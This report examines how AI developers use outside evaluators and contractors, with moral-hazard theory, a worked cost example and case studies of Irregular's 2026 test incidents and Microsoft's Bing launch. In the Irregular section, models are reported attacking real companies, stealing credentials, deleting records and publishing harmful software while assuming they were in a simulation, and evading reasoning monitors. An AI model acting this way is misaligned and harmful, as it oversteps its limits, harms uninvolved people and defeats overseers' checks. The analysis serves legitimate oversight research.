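# How AI developers and governments rely on outside auditors and safety contractors

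## What AI developers delegate, and why delegation can weaken care

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. Their own staff do much of this work, but other organisations also test models before public release (pre-deployment evaluation), check the developers' reasoning, or supply some of the safety measures. Governments rely on developers and contractors to help them judge systems they did not build.

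Outside help can make a model safer but the developer less careful, because a company that expects someone else to catch its mistakes has less reason to catch them itself. Economists have studied this problem for decades in insurance, employment and public contracting, and their concepts apply fairly well to AI.

### The outsiders

Six kinds of organisation take on parts of the work.

- Testing contractors are firms that a developer pays to build and run safety or security tests. Irregular, which specialises in security, is one.
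- Non-profit evaluators design their own tests for particular dangers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for instance, measures how much work a model can do without human help.
- Consultancies review a developer's procedures and lend it staff and specialist advice.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangers to the public and to national security.
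- Data suppliers employ people to write, rate and label the examples from which a model or a safety filter learns what to refuse.
- Partner developers provide a model on which another company builds its products, so that one firm's safety work ends up inside the other firm's product.

An outside evaluator here means any of these when it tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. An auditor has the narrower and more demanding job of checking the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) held in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing of frontier developers in their full sense, with deep access to confidential information, did not yet exist. They estimated that the whole specialised workforce, across non-profits and government institutes, was a few hundred full-time employees. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical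 staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 people. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but nobody seems to dispute that it is small.

### Reasons for going outside

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, gives their reasons for using outsiders in a technical report, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). One reason is skill. A biosecurity specialist may notice a danger in a biological application that an AI researcher would miss, and an experienced hacker can judge whether a model's hacking techniques would work against a real network. Some relevant knowledge is classified, and the developer may not have it. Hiring outsiders for such jobs, which the Forum calls supplementation, spares the developer from "maintaining large standing teams across every possible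 risk domain".

Another reason to delegate is that outsiders can use a different method. In what the Forum calls robustness assessment, they choose their own tests or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. A conclusion deserves more trust if two teams reach it by different methods.

The remaining motive is credibility, since customers and regulators have good reason to distrust a company that assesses its own work. This motive applies mainly to confirmation, in which an outsider checks work the developer has already done. Evaluators may rerun tests whose results fell just short of a danger threshold, ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or look for gaps in the whole argument from test results to the decision to release.

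The Forum also states that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. This is in tension with the remark about standing teams. A developer that uses outside assessors to avoid keeping its own team in a field has replaced some internal capacity there, though that may have been the right choice.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of method and probing by subject experts. For the independent evaluations of GPT-5, outside teams tested early versions of the model. Those testing for biological and hacking risks had versions with and without the usual safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which might reveal deliberate underperformance. The review of method concerned gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download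 and alter. OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the procedure, since few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat it. Their comments changed the final experiment. For the expert probing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version that refuses nothing and scored how much it would help a novice.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors matter as much as its methods. It offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. That is a sensible rule, but an assessor's findings could still affect its chances of getting another contract. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, an evaluator needs written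 approval before any publication, and the "confidential information" it must protect includes its own work product and the terms of the agreement. Another, looser excerpt lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model.

Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Outside testing can therefore be useful, but the worry about delegation is that developers may take less care once they know outsiders are checking.

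### Moral hazard, hidden effort and dependency

A driver with full insurance has less reason to be careful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the work of that year's economics laureates, Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom, uses this example to explain moral hazard. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost or, in the extended sense that matters for testing, because someone else will probably catch the mistake. It requires that interests conflict and that the careless act be hard to observe. An insurer that could watch every mile would pay only for accidents that weren't caused by recklessness. Real insurers can't, so they make the driver pay a deductible. A developer that counts on the state to rescue it after a disaster poses a variant of this problem called charity hazard.

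Hidden effort is also central to the principal–agent problem, in which the party who hires (the principal) cannot see how well the party hired (the agent) works. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) modelled an outcome that depends on both the agent's action and chance, with the principal seeing only the outcome. In one of his examples, a repairman's careful work makes a machine run longer on average, but a well-repaired machine can still break down early, so the owner cannot infer the repairman's effort from the result. If pay depends on the result, the repairman has a reason to work hard but bears the risk of bad luck. A fixed fee removes that risk, but also the incentive. Holmstrom proved that, in his model, any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off, which is the theoretical case for monitoring.

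A developer that hires an evaluator and receives a clean report cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the testing was careless. Although the public has no contract with the developer, it is in a similar position, because it sees releases and accidents but very little of the testing that came before them.

The Academy's survey also covers Holmstrom's 1982 finding that members of a team who share what they jointly produce will generally put in too little effort, since each can rely on the others' effort. Internal and outside test teams are in this position because they jointly produce a safe release. The survey also includes a 1997 study by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny of services whose quality a contract cannot fully specify, mainly private prisons. They found that a private contractor has too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality. Safety testing is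 such a service, because a contract can specify hours and topics but can hardly specify how imaginative the testing must be.

Dependency is a different problem. One party depends on another when it cannot replace it quickly, so the other can dictate terms, or cause harm by failing or leaving. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained how this arises in a 1978 article, reprinted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm* (2009). Once a company has made an investment that is worth much more inside one relationship than anywhere else, its partner can exploit the difference. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a government that hires a foreign firm to run a water system for 30 years. The firm lets the pipes decay near the end of the contract if renewal is in doubt, but if the government signals that it will renew,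 the firm can lower its quality because it no longer fears a rival.

An evaluator that has hired staff and built tools around one developer's unreleased models is in this position, and so is a developer whose release dates depend on one specialist team. Either can be in it without being careless. Brundage and colleagues see the pressure as falling mostly on evaluators, who must stay on good terms with the developer to get access to future models and so have a reason to soften their findings.

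### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They show how a perfectly competent outside evaluator can leave the public worse off.

A developer has a new model that contains a dangerous flaw with probability 10%. Internal testing costs $2 million and finds 60% of such flaws. If the developer releases a flawed model, the flaw does $100 million of harm. The developer bears $40 million of that through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest. Without testing, the developer expects to lose 10% of $40 million, or $4 million. Testing cuts the chance of releasing a flawed model to 4% and the expected loss to $1.6 million. The developer therefore tests, because spending $2 million reduces its expected loss by $2.4 million.

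Now add an outside evaluator who catches half of all flaws, independently of what the internal team catches, and whose fee someone else pays.

| Who tests | Chance of releasing a flaw | Developer's expected share of the harm | Internal testing cost | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $4.0m | – | $4.0m |
| Internal team only | 4% | $1.6m | $2.0m | $3.6m |
| Outside evaluator only | 5% | $2.0m | – | $2.0m |
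| Both | 2% | $0.8m | $2.0m | $2.8m |

With the evaluator in place, internal testing now lowers the developer's expected loss by $1.2 million, from $2 million to $0.8 million, but still costs $2 million. The developer therefore drops it, and the chance of releasing a flaw rises from 4% to 5%. If the developer had kept testing, the chance would have fallen to 2%.

A weaker evaluator does more damage. With these numbers, the developer gives up internal testing once the outside evaluator catches more than one flaw in six, but the public is better off than before only if the evaluator catches more than 60%. If the evaluator catches 20%, internal testing would save the developer $1.92 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it and the risk doubles to 8%.

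The developer's choice is also bad for society. Internal testing alongside the outside evaluator would cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of expected harm. The developer ignores this because most of the benefit goes to other people.

One remedy is to make the developer lose money when the outside evaluator finds a flaw, whether through a delayed release, bad publicity or a fine. The evaluator finds a flaw in 5% of cases without internal testing and in 2% with it, because the internal team has already removed the others. Internal testing therefore saves the developer, on average, 3% of the cost of a finding. It must save another $0.8 million to pay for itself, so the developer tests again if a finding costs more than about $27 million ($0.8 million divided by 3%). Internal testing would also pay for itself, without any penalty for findings, if the developer were liable for more than about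 $67 million of the $100 million.

When outside testing is voluntary, the penalty may well lead a developer to refuse it or choose a more lenient evaluator. Without the penalty, the developer in the example would gain $1.6 million from the evaluator's presence and would pay a fee up to that amount. With a penalty of $27 million per finding, the gain falls to about $250,000.

The example assumes that the developer knows all the probabilities, cares only about expected money, and either tests fully or not at all. It also assumes that repairs cost nothing, no law requires internal testing, no employee insists on it, and customers pay no more for a model that an outsider has examined. Relaxing any of these assumptions could change the answer.

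An outside evaluator also discourages the developer's own testing less if it uses different methods from the internal team than if it repeats the team's work. If the outsider's half of the flaws includes every one that the internal team would miss, internal testing saves exactly the $2 million it costs, and the developer is indifferent to doing it. If the outsider catches only flaws that the internal team would have found anyway, internal testing saves only $0.4 million. This is an argument for the Forum's "robustness" testing, though the Forum does not make it.

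Outside checks can also increase care, most likely when the evaluator examines the developer's testing as well as the model. The developer's effort then becomes partly visible, as in Holmstrom's account of monitoring, and a developer that skipped its tests will have to explain why. Publication can also increase care if customers, insurers or regulators act on what they read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, but they cite no measurement of this effect. The claim that outside checks weaken care in AI also rests on theory.

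In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer (the "generalist") that builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and a company (the "specialist") that adapts it for a particular use and raises that level. The two split the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. Without regulation, extra safety from the generalist makes the product safer and so increases revenue. If a regulator sets a modest minimum that binds only the specialist, the specialist must reach it regardless of how safe the generalist's model is. The generalist can then cut its own effort and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The product can end up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

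In a numerical illustration with three specialists, safety fell in two of the three uses. Setting a minimum safety level for both parties removed the backfiring, and under some settings both parties gained because each could rely on the other's effort. Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring across a wide range of settings, provided that the generalist would invest something in safety without regulation and the specialist still made a profit. These results come from a model with convenient cost curves, and a specialist is not a tester. But the mechanism is the same as in the invented example, where the upstream party takes less care if someone downstream has to fix the problem anyway, and more if it has a duty of its own.

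### Six questions for any arrangement

The terms of a real arrangement determine whether it is more like the bad case or the good one. Six questions identify the terms that matter.

1. Who picks the outsider? Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared ways of organising audits in nine high-risk settings. They rate auditors whom the audited company selects as flexible but prone to leniency, since they want the company to select them again. Public bodies are more independent and slower to move people and money. These are idealised types that they drew from the auditing literature.

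2. Who pays? Evaluators live on a mixture of philanthropy and developers' fees. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows what else to look for: Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, and it ended up auditing work that it had helped to design. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a pooled fund to which all participating laboratories contribute, so that none pays its own examiners. Brundage and colleagues list insurers and industry levies as other possibilities, but they think the evidence too thin to recommend any of them.

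3. What may the outsider see? Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks or less. A few have seen its written reasoning or internal documents. Even generous access has a limit that *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out for AI systems that act on their own: the evidence usually consists of logs and reports from the very system under audit, and the system or its provider could have altered them.

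4. Who decides what the public reads? OpenAI's right of approval is one answer. A narrower one is a redaction right, the developer's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report. The worked example needs findings to hurt if they are to encourage care, and a finding that the developer can keep private hurts much less.

5. Who answers for harm? In the example the developer bore $40 million of a $100 million loss, and everything turned on that share. An outside evaluation may itself reduce it. Brundage and colleagues count it among the benefits of audits that companies using a model can point to them later as proof of reasonable care. If a developer could do the same, the evaluator would weaken the motive for internal testing a second time.

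6. Who can end it? A developer can usually close off access to its next model, and an evaluator can walk away, perhaps at the cost of its best source of work. *Who Can Say No?* asks for more: someone outside the laboratory should hold the power to stop a large training run or the release of a very capable model. It takes its test of independence from NASA, where the team that checks software on which astronauts' lives depend has its own technical staff, managers and budget. Hart's work explains why this question belongs on the list. A contract cannot foresee every dispute, so a great deal depends on who may decide when the parties disagree.

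## One testing contractor for several developers: Irregular in 2026

During safety tests in 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real companies. All four developers used the same testing contractor, Irregular, whose test environment was open to the internet when it should have been sealed. The contracts are secret, but the companies' disclosures show how even capable organisations can run dangerous tests for months without noticing an open network connection.

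### What Irregular sells

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google, founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. The firm is based in Tel Aviv. It has about 35 employees according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, and roughly 45 according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Sequoia Capital, Redpoint Ventures and other investors have invested $80 million at a valuation of $450 million.

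Irregular mainly tests the hacking ability and security of unreleased models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it also sold defensive tools and scoring systems, and advised developers on security and deployment policy. OpenAI cited its tests in the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) of several models, including GPT-5. Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE framework to assess hacking risks in Claude 4, and the British government also used the framework. Irregular both tests models and advises on their safeguards, mixing roles much as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, though nobody seems to have suggested that this contributed to the failures of 2026.

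The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, which human security experts also use for training. The tester builds a simulated network, hides a piece of information (the "flag") on one of its machines, and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. The result helps the developer decide which safeguards the public version needs. Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what the underlying model can do. With the filters off, the isolation of the simulated network is the main protection for everyone outside it.

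According to Irregular's mid-August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an assessment usually takes 48 to 72 hours and involves thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison. The runs that went wrong at Anthropic each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. If runs that long have to fit into two or three days, nobody has much time to read the logs before the results are due.

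### How the models reached real companies

The same test scenario seems to have led to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Irregular was testing whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in the company's database. Its engineers made up a company name and checked whether a real business or website already used it, but they missed a little-known one that did. They then gave the models the name and the simulated company's internal addresses.

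The models also received false information about the network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that its prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models were under the same impression, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, so a model that could not reach the simulated company sometimes searched more widely, found the real one and attacked that instead.

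Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic first counted 6 such runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500.

The matching name does not explain every incident, because Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios. In one, a model published harmful software in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In another, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company. All three had only the open connection in common. Irregular's statement that the issue originated from "a single evaluation scenario" fits the name clash but not Anthropic's other incidents.

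### What each developer disclosed

| Developer | How it learned of the problem | First public account | Outside organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search of test records, 23–24 July | 30 July | Three, plus more in a fourth incident that it disclosed in September |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | From Irregular, date not public | About 6 August | One company |
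| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three companies |

The last column cannot be added up, because models from different developers attacked the same real website. Irregular has not published a total.

Anthropic has disclosed by far the most. It began its search two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On the first day, Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. In the case it considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

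The September assessment also disclosed the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic found it while preparing for an outside review. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR's planned investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. By September it thought that its models had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but carried on, assuming the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5, which published the harmful software, wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a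 simulation. Yet when Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the network was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in the website with the matching name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an undisclosed company, and promised a full retrospective once it had established the facts. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal systems.

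Google disclosed its incident only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, the break-ins happened in May. Google argued that it did not need to disclose them because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real company's system. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution, because one of its models also stopped on its own but continued the attack in most of the repeats when Anthropic re-ran the episode from several points. Google's model may be more reliable, but Google has published no comparable test.

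*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four developers' breaches belonged to one issue, and concludes that the story is mostly about managing a supplier. That conclusion is right about the open connection, which every breach required. But if a model knows it is attacking a real company and continues, that is a problem for its developer, whoever set up the network.

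Some early reports also confused these incidents with the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) listed that break-in among the failures in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI says the two are separate. In the Hugging Face case, the models broke out of OpenAI's own isolated test environment, whereas Irregular's environment was already open. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in July was also separate, and in that case the institute had deliberately given the models internet access.

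### Who should have checked the connection

Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about, which could be quite different failures. In a misunderstanding, Irregular may have left the connection on deliberately because it believed Anthropic wanted it. Irregular does say that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted the connection off and someone made a technical mistake. A written agreement might prevent the first problem, but the companies would have to test the network to find the second.

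OpenAI blames a misconfiguration. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also promises clearer set-up documents "to prevent future misunderstandings". The public still does not know whether the cause was a misconfiguration, a misunderstanding, or both.

No one has said whose job it was to verify the isolation. Anthropic says it could have helped to test every route to the internet beforehand, watch the logs live, and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It also says that both sides could have done more. This looks like the problem of shared effort that Holmstrom described. But the same gaps would appear if neither company had taken the risk seriously, so they do not prove that outsourcing made Anthropic careless. OpenAI's own environment also failed, so keeping the tests in-house does not guarantee care.

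About six months passed between the January incident and the discovery in July. Irregular says the attacks were rare, came late in long runs, and were hard to distinguish from the simulated attacks that fill the logs. This explains fairly well why nobody noticed the attacks, but not how everyone missed the environment's outside connection, which someone could have found before the first run by trying to reach an outside address.

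Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July. On Monday 27 July it told Irregular and began contacting the victims. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July and says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google says it informed its three victims and the federal authorities. OpenAI and Irregular both say the affected parties have been notified, but neither says who told them or when.

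Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the firm would not say whether it had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had already told Google by then, but the public learned of Google's case only later, seven weeks after Anthropic's. Terms like those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts may require a contractor to keep such information confidential. In practice, each developer decided when the public would learn of its own case. Irregular says in its August post that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". That is hard to reconcile with Google's silence at the time, unless Irregular revised the post later.

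### What Irregular changed

Irregular first cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore access until it had a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The August post adds plans for more human review of what models do during tests, an internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment, fresh checks of fictional names before each run, and a white paper on good practice.

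Two security experts criticized Irregular in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the postmortem contained no dates, no names of the people responsible for the repairs, and no criteria by which an outsider could verify them. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering the service. Both objections seem fair.

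Woodward's complaint about the fictional name is less convincing. He noted that Irregular blamed human oversight, the obscurity of the real website and the possibility that new websites appear after a test is designed. He argued that repeated checks would address only the last of these. But a second search might also catch a name the first one missed, though repeating the same poor search probably would not.

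OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which draws partly on CNBC. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google has worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. The developers may have concluded that a firm that has just had a bad accident will be unusually careful, or they may have had no other suitable firm available.

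### Who would pay

Nobody has said publicly who would pay if a victim sued. ComplexDiscovery notes that liability would depend on the facts, the applicable law and the contract terms, which are unknown. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victim was considering legal action or the police had been in touch. The Record said in August that the break-ins could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation.

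A victim might sue the contractor, the developer or both. The contract between those two could include an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. An indemnity generally could not take away the rights of a victim who never signed the contract, but it could change how careful each party is. If Irregular had promised to bear all losses, a developer would have less reason to check Irregular's network. The promise would also be worth only what Irregular and its insurers could pay. The $80 million that Irregular has raised should cover the repair of a website, but it might not cover a serious breach at a bank or a hospital. If the developer bore all the liability, Irregular, which controlled the network, would have less reason than the developer to be careful.

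It therefore makes sense for the parties to share some of the losses, with each share large enough to make checking the connection worth the cost. Such a check costs little, so the shares would not have to be large. Anthropic says that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right attitude for a developer, but the statement is about repairs and does not commit Anthropic to paying anyone.

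### Terms for the next contract

The most detailed practical ideas about contracts to come out of the incidents are in an opinion column in SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals. Its main argument is that testing contracts cover only the particular job and should also cover the infrastructure it runs on. A contract can specify the right targets and exclusions and still fail if the environment does not work as both parties believe.

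The natural starting point is for both parties to sign a set-up document before each test. It would list what the model may attack, whether it has internet access, which safeguards are off, and what the model is told about all of this in its prompt. If Anthropic and Irregular did misunderstand each other, this document would probably have revealed it.

The contract should also name who verifies the isolation from inside the environment, because a document alone cannot reveal a technical mistake. The contractor knows its network best, but people who build an environment tend to miss errors in their own assumptions, so the developer could repeat the check before the first run and after any change. This would require some access to the contractor's infrastructure, which might be awkward if it also holds other clients' material.

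Stop conditions determine when a run must end. In an environment that should be sealed, the rule can simply be that any successful contact with the outside stops the run automatically. For tests that need the internet, someone must draw up a list of permitted destinations. The trigger should probably be network traffic rather than the model's account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tried a new set of monitors that examine models' written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

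Notification should have a deadline and cover every client whose tests used the faulty infrastructure, even if another client's test revealed the fault. In July, Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents three days after identifying them, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. That was fairly quick for a first accident of this kind, but a run lasts about a day, and other clients' models could have attacked someone in the meantime. It is not public whether any did. A 24-hour deadline for both clients and the contractor would shorten the gap. A separate clause should say who must tell victims, because no contract gives them a right to ask.

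All the later steps depend on logs. The SC Media column proposes a dated record of every run, listing the environment version, its actual network settings, the target, the model and its safeguards, and whether other clients shared the system. Anthropic could search its old runs only because it had kept the transcripts, and its first search still missed some.

The column's most original proposal is a retrospective right. If a contractor discovers a serious fault, a client could require it to compare the client's past runs with the faulty configuration and report the result. OpenAI and Google got this information without such a clause, as far as anyone knows, but a small company that buys a similar test has less influence and might never be told. The right would also give contractors a reason to keep good records, since they might have to trace old runs. It would not inform the public, however.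 Google learned about its own runs in July and said nothing until September.

OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Anthropic has set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without hacking safeguards, which they must meet before they start. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that testing was to restart after Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August. Nobody has yet published evidence on how well any of these terms work.

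### One specialist or several

The Next Web argued that concentrating testing in one small firm was a greater risk than the misconfiguration itself. This argument has considerable merit, since one faulty environment exposed outsiders to models from four developers. An error in Irregular's scoring would be less visible than a break-in and perhaps worse, because several developers could underestimate the same danger at once. A government check that used the SOLVE framework might repeat the error, and would then add little protection.

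Developers' dependence on Irregular makes the problem harder to fix. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the AI department of the start-up Von, told CNBC that Irregular was one of the few organisations able to carry out the most advanced security tests, and said METR and Apollo Research had similar expertise. If that is right, a developer that drops Irregular shortly before a release may have to delay the release or test less, so a threat to leave is not very credible.

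A specialist can learn from one client's accident and repair the fault for all of them. Irregular did this in July, when it told the other developers about Anthropic's discovery within days. If each of the four developers had built its own testing environment, each could have made a different mistake, and an accident at one would have revealed little about the others.

A specialist contractor also sees more runs than any one developer, which helps when failures are rare. Suppose four developers each have 100,000 runs, ten of which go wrong. A developer that reads a random 1% of its own runs has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one. A contractor that reads a random 1% of all 400,000 has about a 33% chance. If all four developers read 1% of their own runs, the chance that at least one of them sees a bad run is also about 33%, but that developer then has to tell its competitors about the problem,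 while the contractor already has contacts at all four.

Irregular had this advantage for six months but did not find the fault. A client found it after an unrelated accident at another developer had caused widespread alarm. A specialist can learn once for all its clients only if somebody makes sure it does, and nobody had made sure that Irregular did.

Hiring more contractors would limit how far a single mistake can spread, but it would also mean more test environments to secure, some of them run by less experienced firms. It is probably better to keep the specialist, have someone else check that its test environments are isolated, and have a second firm repeat the tests that a release decision depends on most. The four clients could split the cost of the isolation check. But each would benefit from a check that the other three had paid for, so it may not happen unless every contract requires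 the client to contribute.

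## Relying on a partner's model or a supplier's safety data: Microsoft, Sama and Scale AI

Irregular's tests lasted two or three days, and a client could in principle hire another firm for the next test. Other outside companies are harder to separate from the product. Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI built a safety filter from the judgements of Sama's workers in Nairobi. Scale AI sold training data to most of the large developers and agreed to test models with the US government before one of its customers bought nearly half of the company.

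### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

When one company puts another's model into its own product, each may assume that the other has checked it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to prevent this. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. Reviewers examined, among other things, what the model could do. The companies set up the process in 2021, before any law required it, and Microsoft said they had since used it on several models, including GPT-4.

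Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays this from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the chatbot was already misbehaving during the test in November 2022, much as it did after Microsoft announced it in February 2023. By then, according to Fortune (2023), it had told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. This was an embarrassment rather than a disaster, but a safety board exists to consider this kind of evidence,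 which had been publicly available for about three months.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. The New Yorker blames Microsoft, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relays a similar report about the public launch. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, blamed OpenAI when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News reports that she saw the launch of test versions in India through the Microsoft partnership, without prior safety approval, as a failure by OpenAI to uphold its own processes. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, Piedmont Exedra notes, so the jury heard the testimony that suited his case. The two accounts could still both be true, and Microsoft's 2023 statement is compatible with both, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before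 the general release.

If the reports are right, the partner with a product to launch can bypass a shared approval board. Pressure to skip review can also come from inside the developer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a separate episode in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati testified that she did not believe this was true.

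The joint board's weakness was probably that Microsoft already had a working version of the model and could give users access without the board's approval. Under a firmer arrangement, the partner's engineers would be unable to offer the model to the public until the board released it. The arrangement would also need a penalty for launching early, but OpenAI was badly placed to impose one on a company that had invested billions of dollars in it.

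In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft promised that qualified experts independent of the product teams would attack its high-risk systems before release to look for flaws. These experts are less likely than the product teams to care about the launch date. But the promise covers only testing, and a tester who finds a problem still needs someone with the power to stop the launch.

When OpenAI and Microsoft restructured their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032, and the freedom to pursue the most advanced AI without OpenAI. A safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt OpenAI's releases but has no authority over Microsoft. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft also announced agreements with the American and British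 government institutes to test Microsoft's own frontier models and assess their safeguards. Responsibility is therefore fairly clear when Microsoft builds the model itself. But when it builds on an OpenAI model, something like the Indian test could happen again, unless the contract contains a veto that neither company has made public.

### Sama's labels for OpenAI's safety filter

OpenAI's early language models tended to produce violent, sexist and racist text because they had learned from the internet. Removing all such material from the training data by hand was impractical, so OpenAI wanted a second AI system that could recognise abusive text, block it before it reached a user, and help clean the data for later models. To train this system, people first had to read and label examples of abusive text.

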